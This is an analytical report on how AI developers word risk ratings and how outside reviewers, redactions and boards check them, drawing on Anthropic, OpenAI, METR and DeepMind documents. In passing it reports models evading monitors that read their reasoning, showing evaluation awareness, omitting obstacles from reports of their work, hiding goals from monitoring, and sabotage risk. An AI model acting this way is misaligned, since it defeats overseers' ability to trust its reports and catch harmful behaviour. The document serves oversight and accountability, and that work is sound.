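These readers were judging ordinary statistics, mostly from official sources. A regulator reading a company's assessment of its own product has more reason to be suspicious, and a range from 0.1% to 10% is far wider than the margin of error on an unemployment figure. Trust is also the wrong goal, because an overseer ought to trust a weakly supported estimate less. The experiments still undermine the usual excuse for leaving the range out. A phrase such as "with substantial uncertainty" is the type that reduced trust the most,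 and it also gives the reader the least information.

### Scales that define their words

Several public bodies publish scales that tie words to probabilities. The scales differ at the low end, which matters most for safety claims:

| Scale | Terms for low probabilities | Treatment of doubt about the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK intelligence yardstick | Remote chance: up to about 5%. Highly unlikely: about 10–20%. Unlikely: about 25–35%. | Analysts can add a separate confidence rating |
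| Climate panel | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%. Very unlikely: 0–10%. Unlikely: 0–33%. | A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence |
| European Food Safety Authority | Almost impossible: 0–1%. Extremely unlikely: 1–5%. Very unlikely: 5–10%. Unlikely: 10–33%. | Assessors include it in the probability as far as they can and describe the rest |

The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its terms, so no word fits a probability of 7%. The climate panel's ranges overlap, so a writer can describe an event with a 1% chance as "unlikely". The food authority adapted the panel's scale and removed the overlaps, so each word has both a minimum and a maximum probability.

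The climate panel bases confidence on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. An author can therefore report that an event is unlikely and that confidence in this finding is only medium. On the panel's confidence scale, "very low" describes confidence, whereas Anthropic uses it to describe risk.

The food authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty is the strictest of the three. Under it, assessors who cannot give even an approximate probability should say so plainly and avoid words that imply one. According to the guidance, "negligible" also carries a judgement about what is acceptable, which belongs to the officials who make the decision, and assessors who use the word should define it.

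All of these scales need extra categories to suit catastrophic risk. They put 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million in the same bottom category, although a board would respond to those figures quite differently. Aviation regulators use a scale that extends to much lower probabilities, with the term "extremely improbable" for their one-in-a-billion target.

### Anthropic's ratings since October 2025

Anthropic has published the longest series of overall risk ratings of any AI developer:

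| Report | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
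| April 2026 | Misalignment of Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment of Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a trial. They said they called it a "risk report" because they were not arguing that the company had reached a level of risk set in advance. Without such a level, an overseer could not tell whether the report's rating of "very low" was low enough. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained the rating as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to a catastrophe, but "significant risk" is also undefined.

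In February, Anthropic listed its four ratings in a table without giving a probability for any of them. It described the harm more exactly. Its main concern was sabotage that would greatly increase the likelihood of a later catastrophe, for example by 50% or more.

Right after the table, Anthropic summed up all four risks as "low", although it had rated three of them "very low". Here "low" evidently includes "very low", as "unlikely" includes "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. In August, however, Anthropic treated "low" and "very low" as separate ratings, since it moved from one to the other.

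METR (2026) agreed with the February sabotage rating for Claude Opus 4.6, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The two organisations therefore endorsed the same phrase partly on different evidence. It is not known whether they had similar probabilities in mind, just as Kent did not know whether his colleagues did until he asked them.

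The April rating, "higher than for previous models", gives the direction of change but not its size. The risk could have risen by a tenth or tenfold. Anthropic had also changed the event it was rating. In February it assessed contributions to "catastrophic outcomes" and counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) instead covers the broader category of "significantly harmful outcomes" but excludes "honest mistakes". An overseer cannot tell how much of the difference between the two ratings comes from the model and how much from the definition.

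The update was also vaguer about what would make the risk serious. In February, Anthropic wrote that if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, the harm would be "highly plausible". In April, it wrote only that the likelihood "would be higher".

On April 7, Anthropic wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". Three days later, it clarified this claim in one of its corrections, limiting it to the alignment failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview and promising a path to "significant improvement" instead of a path to keeping risks low. It recorded the change in a log at the front of the document. Anthropic had withdrawn an important reassurance about the future, but it kept the same risk rating.

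According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents, but wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating. It also revised a February weapons rating to "low", but in that case it had found an actual gap in its safeguards, since filters had been off on its contractor platforms.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, goes through the August report's definitions of "known", "severe", "pervasive" and several other terms, but none of those he lists covers "low" or "very low". Readers have to supply their own meanings, and some will use a scale they learned at work. Australia's guidelines on the risk of importing pests and diseases, for example, define "negligible" as up to one in a million, "very low" as 0.1% to 5%, and "low" as 5% to 30%. A quarantine official who applied that scale would conclude that Anthropic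 now saw at least a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic almost certainly did not mean that, but the word "low" doesn't rule it out.

### One word for both the risk and the doubt

Anthropic's decision to let doubt raise the rating is easier to defend than it may seem. Suppose the company's arguments, if sound, imply a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over some period, and that the chance would be 5% if they were unsound. If staff are 95% sure that the arguments are sound, the overall chance is

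0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

If the incidents reduce their confidence to 80%, it becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

The arguments still imply 0.1%, but the overall chance has tripled. Someone who becomes less sure of a reassuring argument should usually expect more harm, which is why Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating.

A more dangerous model could have produced the same result. If staff had remained 95% sure of the arguments, but the arguments now implied a 0.87% chance, the total would again be about 1.1%. If staff have become less sure of the arguments, the board should pay for someone to check them, perhaps by testing whether monitoring would catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. If the model has become more dangerous, the board should ask for stronger safeguards or less access. Directors could not tell which case they were in from either "low" or "1.1%", so they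 need one statement about the risk and another about how far to rely on it.

Anthropic has sometimes stated its confidence separately from its risk rating. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) described the risk as very low and added that it was "reasonably confident" in that assessment. In February, it placed "substantial uncertainty" beside the "low" rating for novel weapons. In August, it included its doubt about misalignment in the rating itself. Only the misalignment rating was adjusted for doubt, so a trustee could not directly compare the two "low" ratings.

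Anthropic explained the August change, but the explanation can get lost when others repeat the rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a move from "very low" to "low" and omitted February's "but not negligible" and April's intermediate step. SiliconANGLE attributed the change to the incidents and left out Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported the old rating. An official who relied on that article would think Anthropic had found its models more dangerous, when it had mainly become less sure of its assessment.

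Undefined words also obscure what people inside a company disagree about. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against raising the rating. The dispute became known because Claude mentioned it in its published review of the assessment. The senior people may have disagreed about the danger, about whether doubt should count towards the rating, or only about where "very low" ends. An overseer would want to know which, since the last would be a dispute about wording rather than safety.

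Mowshowitz noticed another problem. One of the report's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". If that risk is part of the total, and "low" means more than "very low", the total could never have been "very low", whatever the other claims established. If the report had used numbers, staff would have noticed this when they added up the parts.

### Categories at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

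OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly classify what a model can do. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk. The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and kept "High" and "Critical" as capability thresholds. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

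A model can therefore have "High" capability in biology, in OpenAI's terms, and still pose a "low" residual risk, in Anthropic's, if its safeguards work. Before release, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently", so the vague term is now in the safeguard requirement instead of the rating.

OpenAI has found a reasonable way to express doubt within these categories. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The phrase "treated as" makes clear that the classification was a precaution. If Anthropic had written in August that it was "treating a very low risk as low", the reason for the change would have been harder to leave out.

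Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyberattack level but not the level itself. An overseer can learn from this that models are getting closer to the critical level, but not how probable harm is.

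An assessment can rate a model's capability as high and its risk as low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator told only about the threshold might overreact, and one told only that the risk was low would not learn that the models may have crossed it.

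*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's received the highest score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or check whether it had done what it promised. A framework that combined the best practice of all 12 would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

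### The case for numbers and the developers' case against

In the pilot report, Anthropic said it avoided a number because it did not think its staff understood the ways a model could cause a catastrophe well enough to "reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". This is a serious objection to using a number, since a figure such as 0.3% would look like a measurement.

But developers can give a number without having a precise estimate that everyone shares. Anthropic's staff agreed on "very low", and presumably nobody who put the chance at 20% would have accepted that phrase. They could have looked for the lowest ceiling that everyone accepted, and written "below 5%" or "below 1%". If they could not agree on any ceiling, they probably did not really agree on "very low" either, and they should have told the board.

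Numbers also preserve distinctions that words lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common probability words. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that turning a careful estimate into a word can discard information. The study does not show that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because it used questions that were answered soon enough for the forecasts to be scored.

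A number would also let overseers compare AI with other dangers, and developers have some reason to dislike that comparison. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. A 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe, which many people would call "very low", is five times that limit, and the catastrophes in Anthropic's reports would kill far more than 50 people. A company could reply that its models also bring large benefits, or that other companies would create much of the risk anyway, but it would have to make that argument openly, and a regulator could disagree.

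People will probably drop the caveats when they repeat a published 1%, but they also dropped the caveats from Anthropic's words. A developer can make this less likely by putting the range in the same sentence as the estimate. It can also give the full figures to its board and regulators even if it publishes only a defined category.

### Rating the agent on two scales

The table gives the narrowest term that fits each expert's estimate of the chance of a permanent loss, and the mean of the three:

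| Estimate | UK intelligence yardstick | Climate panel's likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 0.1% | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Insurance analyst, 1% | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Mean, 3.7% | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| Data-recovery consultant, 10% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |

The staff could accurately report the mean as "a remote chance" on the yardstick, but most directors would then move on to the next agenda item. On the climate panel's scales, the staff would write "very unlikely, with low confidence", because the evidence is thin and the experts disagree. This wording is better because "low confidence" gives directors a reason to ask what the experts disagree about.

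The board can't use "remote chance" or "very unlikely" to decide whether to spend $400,000 on a year's storage of deleted records, because both phrases cover probabilities above and below the 2% break-even point. Even if the staff choose a well-defined scale, its terms can still leave unclear which side of that point the risk falls on.

If the company had decided to use the mean before seeing the experts' answers, the staff could write: "We put the chance of a permanent loss in the first year at about 4%, which is above the 2% at which longer storage pays for itself. Our confidence in this figure is low. Two of our three experts gave estimates below 2%, and a survey of 50 customers could change our recommendation." The first sentence gives the board a reason to approve the money now, while the other two give it a reason to approve only three months of longer storage, at $100,000, and decide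 about the rest after the survey.

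## Writing the public report and having outsiders check it

The developer of the record-keeping agent has given its board a full assessment, and now customers want to read it. The staff can't publish it in full because it names a customer, explains how the grading works and lists requests that can lead the agent to delete data. They have to write a shorter version, which can leave customers with a different belief from the board's even if everything in it is true.

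Summaries usually drop the conditions first. The board learned that the company expected no more than 25,000 wrongful deletions on English-language databases, in sessions of up to an hour, and that the graders might have missed blanked records. A one-sentence summary could reduce this to "We expect wrongful deletions to stay within our limit."

Redaction can hide more than the secret it is meant to protect. If the staff cut the paragraph about blanked records because it explains the grading, customers won't learn about the weakest point in the argument. The staff could instead write: "We have removed the details of a weakness in our grading that affects three of our five claims." This keeps the details secret, and a customer can still ask who has examined the weakness.

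The staff also choose which side of a threshold to name. "Fewer than 25,000 wrongful deletions" is true whether they expect 300 or 24,900. Most readers would imagine a number well below the threshold, since a writer who expected 24,900 would normally say "about 25,000".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to describe a speed-up from AI that was very close to twofold. The public version said AI had sped up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted by Brinsa). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased this as the work not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

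METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

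METR was right about the wording. A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 estimate was about as uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was a little under half. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not as far as "not yet" suggests.

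Anthropic published "not yet" without saying how uncertain it was, though it could fairly say that this was its best guess. It could easily have included the uncertainty by writing, "We estimate that AI has made our research a little less than twice as fast. The true speedup is probably lower, but it could plausibly be more than twofold." Competitors would learn nothing from this about how to train a model.

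Anthropic's board and trust receive the full report, so the public wording mattered most to officials, investors and customers. It mattered because the company's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Someone who thinks the company is comfortably below two can leave the subject until next year, but someone who thinks it is at about two would want an outside review now.

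About six weeks later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "At least 1.5" is compatible with the earlier "not yet 2", but it gives a lower bound instead of an upper bound, so readers will tend to imagine a higher number.

### METR's own estimate

METR published its assessment on November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models.

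The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times the earlier rate (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of the index, with a 95% confidence interval |
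| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same measurement under other reasonable choices of method |
| 1.4 times | The result with models from all developers included |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement, which also uses evidence it could not publish |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks can support.

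METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the 1.4 is probably the less reliable figure. The public data are not enough to tell which is right.

Mowshowitz notes that including recent unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who followed only public launches would therefore have seen less acceleration than the company could.

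Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times, a year brings about 16 months of progress at the old rate, and at 3 times it brings three years' worth. An Associated Press story, which Scripps News published as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reducing this to "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

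The private estimate was already just below two in August. Much of the apparent jump over the next twelve weeks came from Anthropic naming a ceiling and METR naming a midpoint, but someone who read the August coverage and the later account would probably think Anthropic had sped up sharply.

The two organisations were also measuring slightly different things. Anthropic's public statement concerned how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's headline compares the models' progress with an earlier period, whatever the cause. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total is 2 times the old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and progress without it would be at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have sped progress up by

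2/1.2 ≈ 1.7

On that calculation, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been true in October. The calculation gives too low a figure, because AI was already helping researchers somewhat in the earlier period. It is a better defence of Anthropic's sentence than the gap between 1.97 and 2, but it does not excuse the company for omitting that it found a higher figure plausible.

In its separate review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

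METR's findings reached the public sixteen weeks after July 15. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they made as much progress in that time as they would once have made in about seven months. Any delay in reporting is a bigger problem for an overseer when research is faster.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

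METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may be the most important one in the assessment for anyone planning regulation, but it is also among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

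Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His second reason is better than the usual claim of trade secrecy, because if fast, poorly supervised AI research is the danger, a developer that published its methods could make it worse.

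Anthropic's reason could justify redacting almost anything about the speed of research, because nearly all good evidence on the subject also reveals something about how to do research quickly. It is a strong reason to redact a training technique but a weak one to redact a central estimate or a count of how many staff disagreed. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the reason without endorsing it and thought readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

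Publishing everything would have let outsiders interpret the redacted evidence themselves instead of relying on METR's interpretation, though it would not have settled the argument. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Legislatures and regulators can seek the full version. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, suggested that Congress subpoena it.

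Anthropic's redactions were much lighter a year earlier. In October 2025, METR compared the redacted and full versions of the company's pilot sabotage report and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut. The cuts were fairly small, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance. Only one group of cuts, about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between successive models, affected METR's assessment of the claims. METR asked the company to summarise what it had removed, and in the final report Anthropic disclosed that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, but did not publish the number.

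### Where METR agreed with the sabotage reports

The October 2025 review is useful because METR separately judged each claim's reasoning, the information provided for it, and whether it agreed with the claim. METR agreed that each of nine pathways to catastrophe contributed little risk from Claude Opus 4, and that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks. It only "mostly" agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that the model was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

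METR's main doubt was that a model might act on a bad goal without spelling it out in its written reasoning, somewhat as a person acts on instinct. Staff who monitored the reasoning could then miss the goal. METR also complained that Anthropic had not made clear how complex a task had to be for the claim about hiding to apply. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 with malicious prompts as a sign that the model would struggle with complicated plans. METR gave this evidence almost no weight, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

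METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable. In early 2026, it agreed with the rating for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because that model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR found several subclaims in the sabotage report weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

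Neither of these reasons will last. Limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve, and a model that a company has just finished or, like Anthropic's Model 2, has kept to itself has no record of public use. An overseer who reads "METR agreed" should therefore check whether METR's reasons still apply to the model in question. METR can also agree with a conclusion without accepting the evidence offered for it, as it did in its May 2026 review of another risk section.

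The reviews also improved the reports. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Those fixes also made Anthropic's reasoning look better than it was without outside help. In 2026, METR reviewed both the original February 11 version and a March 3 revision, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. Directing readers to the review of the original is better, because the next report may not get the same scrutiny before the company acts on it.

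Even a careful reviewer can change a rating while summarising it. METR agreed in the body of its 2025 review that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was "very low", but in the executive summary it agreed that the risk was "low". Nobody seems to have objected at the time, but when Anthropic changed its misalignment rating in August 2026, the only change was between those two terms.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind state limits

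OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. It also reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

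This describes a limit fairly well, because it names the behaviour, gives an example and reports a partial remedy. But the remedy is a set of instructions in one product. A bank that runs the same model in its own software may not have those instructions, so its staff would need to know how often the omissions occur without them.

The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A score that matches its predecessor's is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. A summary that repeated "about the same on most tests" but left out these findings would be accurate but too reassuring.

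Google DeepMind's cards tend to state limits by comparing a model with the company's critical capability levels. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company wrote that the model gave accurate and sometimes usable information about chemical, biological and similar weapons, but generally did not give instructions complete enough to significantly help attackers with low or moderate resources. This is more informative than "below the threshold" because readers learn what the model can already do. However, "generally" and "significantly" are vague. Exceptions are all an attacker needs, so an overseer should ask how often the model gave more complete instructions and whether the testers could get them on purpose.

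Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". This gave readers of OpenAI's cards a further reason for caution. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

The resignation is a serious signal because Robinson was well placed to see what happened between a draft and its publication. But "broken" describes a culture, and readers can't use it to identify which sentence in which card to distrust. The reply is about as general. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks earlier gives it some support, but a company can delay a model and still describe it poorly. OpenAI's board could learn much more by asking Robinson whether anyone had softened a finding in a report he worked on, and by comparing the drafts.

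### Who can redact, delay or veto

Outside reviewers can correct a developer's wording only if the developer lets them see the evidence and publish what they find. The terms of access and publication have differed a lot, even between METR's reviews in the same autumn.

METR's September summary for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card is an example of light review. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten working days to test the model. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all of this at the top of its own copy of the summary, but a reader who skipped that note could easily mistake the summary for an independent verdict.

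In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does, and that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), cannot veto their conclusions.

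OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus brief testing | Review and edit it, with METR approving the result |
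| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact it, with METR free to disclose this |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Require some redactions, but not veto it |
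| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Removing Anthropic's veto is an improvement, because under the older terms Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing an unfavourable review, and readers could not have known whether one existed. A delay can still do some of the same damage. If an assessor finds a fault a week before a release and publishes it two months afterwards, customers will already have used the model. A developer that asks for delays should promise to show its board the finding at once, and should set a date after which the assessor may publish regardless.

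A developer's control over the scope of an outside review is easier to overlook than its control over the text of the report. Midway through METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the change; otherwise, readers would not have known that the check had been planned.

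The harshest criticism of these arrangements came before the October terms, when Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR has about 35 employees. By its own account, some have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those people. It takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also objected to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot dismiss.

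Gyges is right about authority, and the new publication rights do not change that, because Anthropic can still withdraw access. METR noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The record gives less support to the charge that METR cannot be independent at all. METR said publicly that Anthropic's wording was less informative than it should have been, that a threshold might already have been crossed, and that most of the best evidence was missing. A captured reviewer would probably have kept quiet about at least one of these. An overseer can reasonably treat METR as an honest and well-informed witness, but not as a substitute for a body that can compel evidence.

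### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" can mean anything from a questionnaire to months of work inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that auditors can tell readers how thoroughly they were able to investigate.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the highest reached in practice as of January 2026. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation. At the third and fourth levels, they take progressively less on trust, and at the fourth they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the upper two levels, for technical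 and organisational reasons. The proposal recommends the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 looks like first-level work. METR's autumn assessment had much of the access that the second level requires, but it covered only one subject, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Neither review could have ruled out deception by Anthropic, and METR did not suggest that they could. This limit matters most when the conclusion is reassuring, because a company that wanted to mislead an auditor would hide bad news.

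The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the system. A second-level audit could find a model dangerous, and a first-level audit could find it harmless. Companies will be tempted to advertise the level as a safety grade, so readers should also look for the auditor's conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public could receive a redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

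Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if auditing spread. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to want the overseeing body, but it gives little reason to doubt the levels, because they make the limits of those organisations' own work easier to see.

### Comparing a summary with its evidence

A board member or regulator who has both versions can compare them in an afternoon. Someone with only the public version can ask the developer most of the same questions.

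1. Wherever the summary has "below", "not yet" or "at least", find the central estimate. If it is close to the named limit, the summary should give the estimate instead.
2. Check that both versions measure the same thing. Staff productivity, the speed of research and the rate at which models improve can differ several times over.
3. Find out what any range covers. A range for errors in the scores can be much narrower than one that includes the choice of method.
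4. Mark every "plausible", "unless" and "we have not tested" in the full version, and see which of them are missing from the summary. Ask who removed them and why.
5. For each redaction, ask which conclusion depends on it and whether anyone outside the company has seen the original. If nobody has, treat that conclusion as the developer's word.
6. Where the summary cites an outside reviewer, establish which version of which document the reviewer saw, and whether the reviewer accepted the argument or only the conclusion.
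7. Read the terms of the review before its findings. Look for any right to edit, delay or veto the text, and for planned checks that never took place.

The fourth check would probably be enough for the record-keeping agent. A customer who asked what had happened to the sentence about blanked records would learn that three of the five claims depended on it. Before installing the agent, the customer could then ask the company to finish checking the graders.

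## Briefing the board

Unlike customers, directors of the company that built the record-keeping agent can read the full assessment, including the paragraph on blanked records. How much it helps them depends on whether they receive it before the decision and understand it well enough to disagree with it.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report and on any release that follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of these decisions afterwards.

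| Matter | Management | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Approves it | Receives it promptly after approval | Receives it promptly after approval |
| Risk report where the risk from other companies' models plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead | Approves it | Must also approve it | Must also approve it |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Selects them | Advises | Must approve them |
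| Changes to the policy | Proposes them | Must approve them | Advises |
| Staff reports of breaches of the policy | Investigates them | Gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of confirmed breaches with a material safety risk | No stated role |

The policy doesn't specify who judges whether an argument played "a major role", so management could decide that it did not and avoid asking the board. GovAI's summary of version 3.0 describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on the argument, so a director who relied on that summary would expect to vote more often than version 3.4 requires.

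Currently, directors may also have to judge a report before any outsider has published a view of it. Management receives the report with comments from staff and any available comments from outsiders, but the list of what then goes to the board and the trust includes only the staff comments alongside the report. In a formal outside review, reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later.

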